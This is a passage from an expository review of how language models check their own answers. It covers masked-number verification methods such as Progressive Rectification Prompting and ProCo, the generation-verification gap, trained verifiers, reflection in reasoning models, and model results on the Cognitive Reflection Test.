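| GPT-4 | 90.8 | 91.6 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 91.9 |

The combination scores highest for every model, but its lead over voting shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.3 as the models improve. The researchers ran each experiment only once because of the expense, so a 0.3-point lead could easily be noise.

Weng and colleagues' method does much worse here than in their own paper and falls below the vote for all three models. Rival researchers ran this comparison, but their explanation is plausible. Rewriting the question as a statement gives the model another chance to make a mistake. In one problem about a class of 50 students, the number who like to play music is twice the number who prefer basketball. The rewritten version attached "twice" to video games instead, so the model checked the correct answer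 against a different problem. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by leaving the question unchanged and adding a fixed sentence that states the candidate answer and asks for x.

With GPT-3.5-Turbo, voting failed on 505 of the 4,076 problems. In 211 of those failures, no sample contained the correct answer, so a check could not have found it. In the other 294, the correct answer was among the samples but lost the vote. A perfect check would have eliminated all 294 of these failures, while adding the recovery score reduced them to 240, a drop of about 18 percent.

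One reason for the modest improvement is that models recover the hidden number from wrong answers too often. Jiang and colleagues found that correct answers led to the number twice as often as wrong ones. This supports the method, as they say, but a wrong answer should hardly ever lead back to a number that the answer depends on. When it does, the backward calculation is probably wrong too, perhaps because of the same misreading that produced the answer.

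The amount of computation depends on how much the samples disagree. For a GSM8K problem where the samples give two different answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo has to produce 10 solutions and then about 61 recoveries. When all ten samples agree, the check can be skipped. Using the same computation for more votes may not help, since the researchers found that voting stops improving once the number of samples is fairly large.

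### Trying again after a failed check

Both of these methods choose among answers the model has already produced. A failed check can also prompt the model to produce a new answer, as in Progressive Rectification Prompting, which Wu, Jiang and Shen (2023) present in *Get an A in Math*. They took the idea of substituting answers back from a 1990 guide to study skills.

The model first solves the problem. The method then hides one of the problem's numbers, chosen at random, and asks the model to recover it from the answer. If the recovered number matches the original, the method accepts the answer. If it doesn't, the method adds the answer to a list of rejected answers, and the model solves the problem again with a note that the correct answer is likely not on the list. The cycle runs at most five times, and if no answer passes, the method uses the last one.

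In one example, seven students share 42 apples equally. The model multiplied 7 by 42, divided the result by 7 and answered 42. The method then hid the number of apples. Seven students with 42 apples each would need 294 apples, not 42, so the check rejected the answer. The model gave 42 again despite the note, and the check rejected it again. On the third attempt, the model answered 6. The method then hid the number of students instead, and 42 ÷ 6 gave 7, which matched the number in the problem.

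The note resembles the hint "10 cents is not the answer" that Meyer and Frederick gave people, and it seems to have similar limits. It rules out one number without showing what was wrong with the reasoning. The check has just revealed that the model's answer would require 294 apples, but the note mentions only the 42.

Wu and colleagues tested their method with text-davinci-003 on eight datasets. Average accuracy rose from 77.3 percent with one attempt to 90.5 percent, a much larger gain than either scoring method achieved over a single attempt. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 60.8 to 73.6 percent, but a vote among ten answers reached 70.7 percent, so most of that gain was available without any checking. On SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems, the method scored 86.2 percent and the vote 81.7. The two approaches generate a similar number of outputs, since five rounds of the method take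 at most 11, not counting the short ones that only extract the final number.

*Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProCo, short for Progressive Correction, a successor from an overlapping team. It makes two changes that matter for arithmetic. ProCo chooses a number likely to be relevant instead of picking one at random, and if the model repeats the answer that the check has just rejected, ProCo stops and accepts it. The second change protects a correct answer from a faulty check, but in the apple problem it would have accepted 42.

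With GPT-3.5-Turbo and at most three rounds, ProCo raised accuracy from 78.6 to 87.1 percent on GSM8K, from 51.3 to 65.2 percent on the multiple-choice algebra set AQuA, and from 37.9 to 41.5 percent on the competition problems in MATH. The open model Mixtral-8x7B gained less on each, between 1.8 and 5.1 points. GPT-4 went from 95.5 to 97.6 percent on GSM8K, the only arithmetic set it was tested on. Asking GPT-3.5-Turbo only to review its answer and find mistakes lowered its GSM8K score to 75.1 percent, so recovering the hidden number seems to contribute to ProCo's gain.

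ProCo also beat voting, but the researchers allowed only three votes, to match ProCo's three rounds. Three votes make a weak baseline, because a wrong answer is outvoted only if the other two agree. Jiang and colleagues got 86.4 percent on GSM8K from ten votes, with a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo and a different prompt. The two results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that more votes would have eliminated most of ProCo's lead.

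The table shows the four methods on GSM8K. The output counts are rough calculations from the procedures. The percentages come from different models and prompts, so they are best compared within a row.

| Method | Model | One attempt | Vote | With the check | Outputs per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | code-davinci-002 | 60.8% | 78.0% | 65.1%, or 78.3% after a vote | about 114 without the vote |
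| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 80.7% | 86.4% | 87.4% | about 71 with two rival answers |
| Progressive Rectification Prompting | text-davinci-003 | 60.8% | 70.7% | 73.6% | at most 11 |
| ProCo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.6% | below ProCo, with three votes | 87.1% | at most 7 |

These results are dated, since the strongest model in any of the four papers is an early GPT-4. It already solved about 95 percent of GSM8K problems in one attempt, so a check could improve its score only slightly.

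### Which number to hide

The check only works if the answer depends on the hidden number. Weng and colleagues give the example of Dana, who earns $13 an hour and works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday. The problem is to find her weekend earnings, which are 13 hours × $13 = $169. If Friday's 9 is hidden, the model can't recover it from any answer, because Dana's weekend earnings are the same however many hours she works on Friday.

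Hiding an irrelevant number does little harm if a method counts recoveries, because the number adds nothing to any candidate's score, as Jiang and colleagues point out about their own method. The harm is greater if one failure is enough to reject an answer. Progressive Rectification Prompting has the model reply "Unknown" when the hidden number is irrelevant. That reply doesn't match the hidden 9, so the method would add the correct $169 to its list of rejected answers.

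Somewhat surprisingly, this method improved accuracy most on two datasets in which every problem contains irrelevant information, from 70.7 to 93.1 percent on one and from 62.5 to 87.1 percent on the other. The model often uses an irrelevant number in its first answer to such problems, and a new attempt gives it another chance to leave that number out. This benefit may outweigh the harm done when the check rejects correct answers by mistake.

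ProCo reduces the problem by hiding a number from the sentence closest in meaning to the question. To find that sentence, it uses a small language model to convert the sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compares each with the question. In Dana's problem, the hidden number would probably be her hourly pay, and working back from $169 does recover it. But similar wording doesn't guarantee relevance, because a distracting sentence can also resemble the question.

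Hiding a relevant number may still not expose a wrong answer. Suppose Anna and Ben are 4 years apart, Anna is older, and Ben is 10, so Anna is 14. If the solver hides the 4, the wrong answer 6 also passes, because 6 and 10 are 4 apart and this check doesn't use the fact that Anna is older. If the solver hides Ben's age instead, the answer 6 would make Ben 2 rather than 10, so the check rejects it.

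The check can also reject a correct answer, because one answer may fit many values of the hidden number. If 100 pupils need buses that hold 40 each, the answer is 3 buses. Given that answer, there could be anywhere from 81 to 120 pupils if the 100 is hidden, and each bus could hold anywhere from 34 to 49 if the 40 is hidden. A check that requires an exact match will therefore usually reject the correct answer, whichever number is hidden. Ordinary substitution confirms it, since 3 buses hold 120 pupils and 2 hold only 80.

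Exact matching can fail on factual questions, where the hidden item is a name. When ProCo hid "Skylar" in a question about a television character, the model recovered "Skylar Storm". For such questions, ProCo instead asks the model a second question, whether the recovered item could also be right. It still uses an exact match for arithmetic.

### Hiding one number or all of them

Hiding every number in turn sounds safer than hiding one, and in most of Weng and colleagues' experiments it did give higher accuracy. Wu and colleagues got the opposite result when they developed Progressive Rectification Prompting. They gave the model only correct answers and measured how often the check accepted them:

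| Dataset | One number, chosen at random | Every number in turn, all must match |
|---|---|---|
| AddSub | 88.2% | 74.5% |
| SingleEq | 89.5% | 78.8% |

The two findings are compatible because Weng and colleagues added up the recoveries, while Wu and colleagues required every one to succeed, a stricter rule that is bound to reject more correct answers. AddSub problems contain 2.6 numbers on average and SingleEq problems 2.2. If the model failed on each number independently, at the rate in the middle column, about 72 percent of correct AddSub answers and 78 percent of correct SingleEq answers would pass on every number, which is close to what the researchers found.

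The experiment included no wrong answers, so it can't show which rule is better overall. Requiring every number to match should also catch more errors. In the example of Anna and Ben, that rule would reject 6 whichever number came first.

Irrelevant numbers explain some of the false rejections in AddSub, where about 31 percent of the problems contain information that the solver doesn't need. SingleEq has no such problems, yet the check still rejected about one correct answer in ten, so the backward calculation itself must have gone wrong there. *Get an A in Math* gives an example of this from another dataset, in which someone has read 13 books and watched 12 films. The model correctly answered that the person had read 1 more book than the number of films they had watched. When asked to recover the 13 from that answer, it produced 11.

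A random slip of this kind is far more likely to make the check reject a right answer than accept a wrong one, because a wrong result seldom equals the hidden number by chance. Such slips mostly average out when a method counts recoveries over many attempts, but when it acts on a single failure, they cause extra work and a misleading note to avoid the correct answer.

### Letting a program do the arithmetic

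A computer can remove these slips from the check if the model writes the conditions as a program and leaves the sums to the machine. For the bat and ball, in whole cents, three lines are enough:

```
ball = 10
bat = ball + 100
print(ball + bat == 110)
```

The program prints "False", and with 5 in the first line it prints "True". The model still has to turn the text into code, and the remaining errors will occur in that step. A program can even perform the empty check. If the second line were `bat = 110 - ball`, the last line would print "True" for any price.

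A related method uses programs to check the solution instead of the problem's conditions. Toh, Ghosal and Poria (2024), in *Not All Votes Count!*, sampled 16 written solutions to each problem and had a model translate each one into a Python program. They discarded any solution whose answer differed from its program's output and took a vote among the rest. If none remained, they took the vote among all 16.

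Translating a solution into a program and running it catches arithmetic mistakes in a correctly set-up calculation. It can't be relied on to catch the bat-and-ball error, because a faithful translation of "110 − 100 = 10" also prints 10, so the intuitive wrong answer still counts in the vote. A program that tests the ball's price against both conditions in the problem would reject it.

Toh and colleagues tried 13 open models on eight datasets, and their method matched or beat the vote every time. On GSM8K, it raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 41.3 to 59.5 percent but added only 0.6 points for the newer Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 92.6 percent. They attribute the difference to weaker models making more errors that a program can catch.

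Part of the gain may also have come from a stronger model's help. Phi-3-mini, which is much better at mathematics than Llama-2-7B, wrote all the programs for every dataset except the hardest, and it may have corrected some mistakes while translating. The fairest test of self-verification is Phi-3-mini checking its own solutions, where accuracy on GSM8K rose from 92.2 to 93.1 percent. The method needs 16 solutions and 16 programs per problem, or 32 outputs, again without counting the extraction of answers. Running the programs takes very little compute.

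### What later work does instead

Jiang and colleagues point to MetaMath, a later project that creates backward questions as extra training material, much as Pólya did for students. A model trained this way practices reasoning from an answer to a given number, but it doesn't necessarily check its answer when it solves a new problem.

In *Solving Math Word Problems Using Estimation Verification and Equation Generation*, Piehl, Wilson and colleagues (2025) describe Progressive Rectification Prompting as one of the leading earlier methods, but they check answers with an estimate instead of a hidden number. GPT-3.5-Turbo breaks the problem into simple statements and writes equations, which a separate program solves exactly. The model then estimates the answer from the same statements. If the estimate is within 40 or 50 percent of the exact result, depending on the dataset, the result stands.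 Otherwise the model solves the problem again with the estimate as a hint.

The researchers allow a wide margin because they reason that a mistake in an equation tends to put the answer far off. The check added 8 to 13 points on the three datasets where they tested the method with and without it. The full method reached 82.2 percent on GSM8K, below the 84.3 percent of an earlier method that has the model identify and ignore irrelevant conditions. But it scored highest of the methods compared on SVAMP and on a set of algebra problems.

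Checking an answer against an estimate avoids having to choose which number to hide, and it tolerates small errors. But it is poorly suited to catching lures, which tend to be plausible numbers. If the equations gave 10 cents for the ball, even a correct estimate of 5 cents would fall within the 50 percent margin, and a model prone to answering 10 cents would probably estimate something close to that anyway.

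A different approach trains the model to judge its own answers. *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) applies this to models that take images as well as text. The model scores each answer it produces, and the scores rank the candidates. Training rewards the model for scoring better answers above worse ones. Compared with a simpler reward that treated each score only as right or wrong, this raised a standard measure of ranking quality, which runs from 0 to 1, by up to 0.19.

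A trained score takes much less computation to use, since it arrives with the answer and needs no backward calculations. But the training requires examples with known answers, and a low score doesn't show what is wrong. A failed masked-condition check shows a specific mismatch, and anyone can verify that a result of $1.20 doesn't match the $1.10 in the problem.

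## Whether a language model's check catches its own errors

In the bat-and-ball problem, checking a proposed price for the ball takes only addition, while finding the price takes some algebra or a lucky guess. Because checking often looks easier than solving, researchers have hoped that a language model could improve its answers by judging them. A model that judges well enough can discard some of its wrong answers. The *generation-verification gap* is the difference between how well a solver produces correct answers and how well it judges proposed ones.

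### What a check adds

Comparing two percentages is a poor way to measure the gap. Suppose a model solves 80 percent of a set of problems and then calls every one of its answers correct. Its verdicts are right 80 percent of the time, but it has found no errors. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, instead measure how much accuracy rises when the verdicts decide which answers to keep:

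gap(*f*, *g*) = J(*f*[w(û_g)]) − J(*f*)

Here *f* is the model that produces the answers, *g* is the model that checks them, and J(*f*) is the share of *f*'s answers that are correct. The checker gives each answer a score, û_g, which the function w turns into a weight. In the simplest case, the weight is 1 for kept answers and 0 for discarded ones. The first term is therefore the accuracy after the check, and the second is the accuracy before it. When a model checks itself, *f* and *g* are the same.

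A model that is already right 99 percent of the time can improve by at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also calculate a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the largest gain possible.

The table shows four possible checks of the same 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The numbers are invented.

| Check | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Accuracy of accepted answers |
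|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| Good | 72 | 8 | 5 | 15 | 93.5% |
| Useless | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 | 80% |
| Harmful | 60 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 76.9% |

If a share *p* of the answers is right, and the check accepts a share *a* of the right answers and *b* of the wrong ones, accuracy changes by

*p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

So the check helps if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and hurts if it does the opposite.

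When a problem has a lure, a model's check can accept wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose a model answers 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem 70 percent of the time and 5 cents 30 percent of the time, and it checks each answer by solving the problem again and comparing. It will accept 10 cents 70 percent of the time and 5 cents 30 percent of the time. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 49 of the 70 wrong ones and 9 of the 30 right ones, so accuracy falls from 30 percent to about 16 percent among the answers it keeps. A correct substitution check would keep only the 30 right answers.

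Accuracy also depends on what the model does with the answers it rejects. The good check in the table raises accuracy to 93.5 percent if the model discards rejected answers and samples new ones until one passes. If the model instead has to revise every answer the same check rejects, the 8 right ones become wrong, because each problem has only one correct answer. The model then has to fix 8 of the 15 wrong ones to break even. If it fixes only 5, accuracy falls from 80 to 77 percent.

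In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measure verifier gain, which is the last column of the table minus the solver's original accuracy. To test whether it predicts actual gains, they paired 12 models in all 144 combinations and let each solver try up to ten times, stopping when the checker accepted an answer. The predicted gains correlated well with the actual ones.

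A correlation doesn't show that the predicted gains were the right size, though, and a single figure for a whole set of problems can be too optimistic. Suppose a solver is right 90 percent of the time on one problem and 10 percent of the time on another, and a check accepts 80 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones on both. Across both problems, 67 percent of the accepted answers are right, up from 50 percent before the check. But the solver has to answer both problems, and after the check it is right 95 percent of the time on the first and 18 percent on the second, an average of 56 percent. The combined figure is higher because many of the accepted right answers came from the problem that was already easy. The second problem resembles one with a strong lure, where a new attempt usually produces the same wrong answer. Song and colleagues' definition avoids this distortion because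 it filters each problem's answers separately.

### Easy checks that models do badly

Sudoku is a standard example of a puzzle that is hard to solve and easy to check. Song and colleagues used 288 small puzzles on a four-by-four grid, each with a single solution. To check a grid, a solver only has to confirm that the given digits are unchanged and that every row, column and two-by-two block contains the numbers 1 to 4. The table shows results for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2, measured in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

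| Model size | Accuracy before the check | Change after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.66% | −0.09 points |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62% | +0.04 points |
| 7 billion | 2.09% | −0.07 points |
| 72 billion | 8.82% | +16.99 points |

The check nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy but didn't improve the others'. The two smallest models may have produced too few correct answers for the check to help. The researchers sampled 128 answers to each puzzle, and at about 0.65 percent accuracy, these models averaged less than one correct grid per puzzle. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged between two and three and still didn't improve, which suggests that it couldn't distinguish correct grids from wrong ones.

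People usually call a check easy when it takes few steps, assuming that nobody makes a mistake in any of them. A four-by-four sudoku has 12 rows, columns and blocks in total. If a model judged each one correctly 95 percent of the time, independently, it would judge all 12 correctly only about 54 percent of the time. Song and colleagues suggest another reason, that most models have seen plenty of checked mathematics in their training data but few checked sudokus. They admit that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

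Gains were smaller but more widespread on familiar mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, medium-sized and large models always gained when they wrote out their reasoning before judging an answer. The smallest models gained nothing from nearly all of the methods. In the Qwen-2 family, a yes-or-no verdict after written reasoning added 0.2 to 2.5 points, while keeping only the answers that passed three different kinds of check added 3.1 to 7.6 points.

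None of these methods required substitution. One used the probability that the model would label an answer "Correct", another had the model score an answer from 1 to 10 and justify the score, and a third compared answers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. When scoring their own answers, the models gave 10 most often.

On trivia questions, the gap almost vanished. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41.5 percent of 3,610 questions correctly, and checking added less than one percentage point. This is expected because a trivia question usually contains no condition to test an answer against. To confirm an answer, the model needs the fact itself, and if it could produce that fact, it would probably have done so the first time.

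Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern across nine tasks. Checking helped more with grade-school and competition mathematics, sudoku and a logic puzzle called 3SAT than with general knowledge and science questions. In 3SAT, the solver must set variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. The natural way to check a solution is to substitute the values into each clause. However, the researchers let the models reason as they liked before giving a verdict, so the gains don't show how often the models used substitution.

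Multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers) was among the tasks that gained less. Lu and colleagues say this is because a matrix product, unlike a sudoku, has no shortcut for checking it, but one does exist. To test whether A times B equals C, a solver can multiply a short list of random numbers by B and then by A, multiply the same list by C, and compare the results. A wrong C will usually give a different result, and the test takes far less arithmetic than the full product. But a model would have to think of this test and carry it out correctly, so the shortcut may not help in practice.

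### Trained verifiers and untrained reviews

Early evidence for checking came from models that OpenAI's researchers had trained specifically to judge answers. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K and used it as follows:

1. They briefly trained one model, the generator, on about 7,500 problems with written solutions.
2. The generator wrote 100 new solutions to each problem. The researchers labelled each solution right or wrong by comparing its final answer with an *answer key*, a set of answers known to be correct.
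3. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the probability that a solution was right.
4. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions, and the verifier picked the one with the highest score.

With the full training set, using a verifier improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The verifier didn't help with small training sets, perhaps because it memorized the correct answers instead of learning to recognize good reasoning.

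The verifier only produced scores and never wrote down a calculation that substituted an answer back into the problem. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and they suspect that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse signs of a good solution. This suspicion is supported by another result, in which a verifier with 6 billion parameters improved accuracy as the number of solutions grew to 400, but accuracy fell beyond that. With more solutions, it is more likely that one of them is wrong but has features that the verifier scores highly. A correct substitution check doesn't have this weakness on a problem with only one correct answer, because a wrong answer fails however well the solution is written.

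The verifier also learned to approve some faulty reasoning, because a solution whose final number matched the answer key counted as right even if its reasoning was wrong.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) later studied whether a model could correct its first response without the special training, using only its own abilities, which they call intrinsic self-correction. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, they reported that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and that their performance sometimes got worse. In the ProCo study, GPT-3.5-Turbo's GSM8K score likewise fell after a plain request to find mistakes.

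These results are consistent with the success of trained verifiers. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier was trained with an answer key and chose among 100 solutions, so if it rejected a correct one, other correct ones usually remained. A model that revises its only answer has no other solution to fall back on. GPT-3.5-Turbo had already answered nearly four in five GSM8K problems correctly, and a review could not improve those answers but could make them wrong. A general request to find mistakes may also suggest that there is one.

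The type of problem may matter as well. Many GSM8K problems leave no spare condition to test, so a review often amounts to doing the sum again. A plan, however, has conditions that a solver can test one at a time, since each step must be possible when its turn comes and the last must reach the goal. If a model misses an error in a plan, it has either skipped one of these tests or got it wrong. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), by Stechly and colleagues, examines planning tasks along with reasoning tasks. Lu and colleagues list Stechly and colleagues among the researchers sceptical of models' ability to evaluate and improve their own work.

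### Finding the checks in a model's reasoning

The doubts about self-correction arose before reasoning models became common. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and developers often train it with rewards for correct final answers. These models frequently check their work without being asked. Researchers who study this must first decide which parts of the chain of thought count as checking.

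The simplest method is to search for keywords. Lu and colleagues looked for phrases such as "let me check", "reconsider" and "that's wrong". They found at least one in 96 percent of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73 percent from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1 to 2 percent from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama3 families. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) uses two English keywords, "Wait" and "But", to split the reasoning into chunks, then looks for the earliest chunk that contains the final answer. Keywords are quick to count, but "but" can introduce something other than a check, and a model can put 5 cents back into the problem without using any keyword.

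Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, label each sentence a model writes as reading, analysing, planning, carrying out, exploring, verifying, monitoring or answering. These categories come from the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld, who developed them in the 1980s from recordings of people thinking aloud as they solved problems. The researchers collected 410,991 sentences from 15 models working on 100 olympiad-level problems and had GPT-5 label them. GPT-5's labels matched human labels on 86 percent of the 7,067 sentences that people had also labelled.

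The labelling guide gives "Plugging it back in..." as a typical sign of verification. But the same category includes double-checking a calculation, trying another method, estimating bounds and remarking that a result seems reasonable, so the category's totals don't show how often models substitute their answers back into the problem.

The verifying category may also miss part of a substitution check. The guide puts sentences that carry out a calculation in a different category, and its example is a sentence that substitutes *x* = 3 into an equation and works out the result. In a check of the ball's price, "Let me plug 5 cents back in" would count as verifying, but "The bat is then $1.05, and the total is $1.10" could count as carrying out. This was a common confusion for GPT-5. Of the 1,148 sentences that people had labelled as verifying, GPT-5 put 89 under carrying out.

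The table shows how much of four models' output was verification, measured in tokens (the words and word fragments a model writes). The last column covers only 50 problems from GSM8K.

| Model | Olympiad-level problems | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 10.2% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-3-32B, reasoning | 10.5% | 55.9% |
| Qwen-3-32B, ordinary mode | 3.4% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, ordinary | 4.5% | 1.4% |

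Percentages understate the difference on the harder problems, because reasoning models also write much more. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 940 tokens of verification there, and Gemini-2.0-Flash averaged 50. More surprisingly, Qwen-3-32B devoted 55.9 percent of its output to verification on problems that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve, while DeepSeek-R1 devoted a smaller share on these than on the olympiad problems. So the amount of checking doesn't depend only on how hard the problem is.

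Li and colleagues also looked for features that predicted a correct answer in 500 solutions by five reasoning models. Solutions were more often right when verification made up a larger share of them and when the model verified directly after stating an answer. They were more often wrong when the model went straight from a tentative idea to verifying. This pattern is encouraging because testing a stated answer is closer to a substitution check than testing a vague idea is, but it is only a correlation. Problem difficulty may explain it, since a model may be more likely to have an answer it can test on an easier problem and to still be trying out ideas on a harder one.

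### How often a later check changes the answer

A model may write pages of checking and still end with the answer it started with. In *First Try Matters* (2025), Kang, Deng and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave five sets of mathematics problems to eight reasoning models and collected 3,427 solutions from each. Another language model then marked every line containing a proposed answer. People reviewed 426 of these answers and judged that 94 percent had been extracted correctly.

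The researchers call everything between one proposed answer and the next a reflection. Over 90 percent of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflections took up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2 percent figure understates how well the checks work, because most reflections start from a right answer and have nothing to correct. The share of wrong first answers that had disappeared by the end is more informative. The table shows this share for two of the models, calculated from the accuracy of their first and final answers. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions, and AIME is harder.

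| Problems | Qwen3-8B, first → final | Net change in errors | DeepSeek-R1-0528, first → final | Net change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 92.2% → 97.4% | −67% | 95.2% → 98.4% | −67% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% → 80.3% | −28% | 78.4% → 82.6% | −19% |
| AMC | 91.6% → 92.8% | −14% | 96.4% → 95.8% | +17% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% → 70.8% | −9% | 85.8% → 86.2% | −3% |
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% → 82.1% | −2% | 89.6% → 90.0% | −4% |

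On Math500, the easiest set, two thirds of the errors were gone by the end, compared with hardly any on AIME 2024. Some of the apparent improvement on Math500 may come from mistakes in extracting the answers. Only 7.8 percent of Qwen3-8B's first answers there were marked wrong, and if the extractor misread even a few correct ones, the model would seem to have corrected errors it never made.

A second experiment suggests that much of the improvement is real. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect the first proposed answer and made Qwen3-8B stop there. Its accuracy on Math500 fell from 97.4 to 94.4 percent, so its error rate more than doubled. Across all five sets, stopping early shortened the responses by 29.9 percent and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

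Kang and colleagues also found that the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. Qwen3-8B proposed an answer 6.9 times per solution on Math500, counting repetitions, but only 3.7 times on AIME 2025. They take this as a sign that models check in the wrong place. The results in the table partly justify the pattern, since continuing after the first answer also removed the largest share of errors on Math500. Perhaps mistakes on easier problems are mostly slips, which a second look can find, while on a hard problem the model may lack a method that works. These results don't isolate the effect of substitution, because the study counts substitution checks together with second methods, rereadings of the question and restatements of the answer.

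Training on more reflections does not seem to make models better at correcting themselves. The researchers trained two smaller models on solutions cut off at different points, from the first proposed answer to the sixth, while keeping the total amount of text equal. Models trained on the longest solutions scored about 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this, and later corrections for only 0.3.

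They then varied how many of the training solutions included a successful correction, from none to all, but this made no clear difference to how often the model corrected itself. After a wrong answer, its next one was right about 4 to 6 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, had much the same effect in two other models. It improved their first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 points and added at most 0.3 points through later reflection. So a model can learn from text full of checks without becoming much better at checking. It may instead learn to solve the problem from seeing several approaches to it.

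### Checking another solver's answer

If a model's check tends to repeat its mistakes, an answer from a different model should be easier to judge. In a study of 37 models, Lu and colleagues compared how models judged their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from different families. The judging model saw the problem and the answer, reasoned in writing, and then labelled the answer correct or incorrect.

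Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of models from another family. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. In a further test with 12 models, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose written solutions were closer in meaning to their own.

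The gains would differ even without the most obvious cause, a bias in models towards reasoning like their own. By the formula above, a check that accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones adds 22 points for a solver that is right 60 percent of the time, but only 6 points for one that is right 90 percent of the time. When a strong model checks itself, the solver is strong, but many of the solvers in other families are weaker. Weaker solvers' errors may also be easier to spot. Song and colleagues found that, with the same verifier, the gap shrank as the generator improved, and they attribute this to errors that are harder to detect.

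A reasoning model may also have checked its answer several times before giving it. If so, the remaining errors are ones it couldn't find by checking, and another check of the same kind will probably miss them too. Lu and colleagues propose this to explain why Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gain almost nothing from a separate check of their own answers.

Lu and colleagues compare the results with the human tendency to judge oneself too favourably. Meyer and Frederick's experiment with prices of $100 and $10 is a closer parallel, because the numbers stayed the same and only their origin changed. In Lu and colleagues' study, the answers changed along with the solver. To match the human experiment, researchers would have to show the same wrong answers to the model that produced them and to an equally capable model that hadn't.

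The two studies also asked different questions. Meyer and Frederick asked about one specific condition, while Lu and colleagues' verifiers had to find the conditions and decide how to test them. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people did badly at that harder task when judging an AI assistant's answers, so the advantage of judging someone else's answer may depend on whether the question specifies what to check.

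For models, Lu and colleagues recommend a verifier that "thinks differently" from the solver. This makes sense if the verifier checks by solving the problem again, because two models with different weaknesses will rarely reach the same wrong answer. Using a different model should help less with a lure, which by definition attracts many solvers to the same number. If both models tend to answer 10 cents, the second will confirm the first. A verifier that correctly substitutes 10 cents into the problem will reject it, whichever model proposed it. The study can't distinguish the effects of re-solving and substitution, but a follow-up could, by telling half of the verifiers to test each condition in turn and write down the result before giving a verdict.

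## When a language model misreads or misremembers the problem

A verifier that correctly substitutes 10 cents into the bat-and-ball problem will reject that answer, but only if it is working with the right problem. A language model may misread the text, as people do. Or a famous puzzle may have appeared so often in its training data that the model answers the famous version even when the wording is different.

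### Language models on the CRT

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, made the same mistakes as people. *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2021) reports that it often gave the intuitive wrong answer to Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) questions, even after the researchers changed the numbers. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave its most capable version the three original CRT questions, and it gave the intuitive wrong answer to each. They also tried a nonsensical version in which the bat costs $1.00 more than the *bat*, and GPT-3 still answered 10 cents. This doesn't prove much on its own, since the model could have treated the second "bat" as a typo and given the intuitive wrong answer to the original problem.

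Binz and Schulz warned that GPT-3 had probably seen such well-known questions in training. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, reduced the role of memory by using new versions of the questions. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The intuitive but wrong answer for the price of the rice cooker is $160, and the correct answer is $80.

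Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, report results for 150 such questions, 50 for each of the three CRT problems, plus 50 trick questions about facts. The smallest models mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor intuitive. Larger models gave the intuitive wrong answer more often, presumably because a model has to be able to subtract before it can make this mistake. The last version of GPT-3, text-davinci-003, gave the intuitive wrong answer on 86.7 percent of the CRT questions and the correct answer on 5.3 percent. Telling it to think step by step raised the share of correct answers only to 18 percent.

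The error then largely disappeared. ChatGPT answered 79.5 percent of all 200 questions correctly. GPT-4 answered 98.6 percent of the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) questions correctly and never gave the intuitive wrong answer to them.

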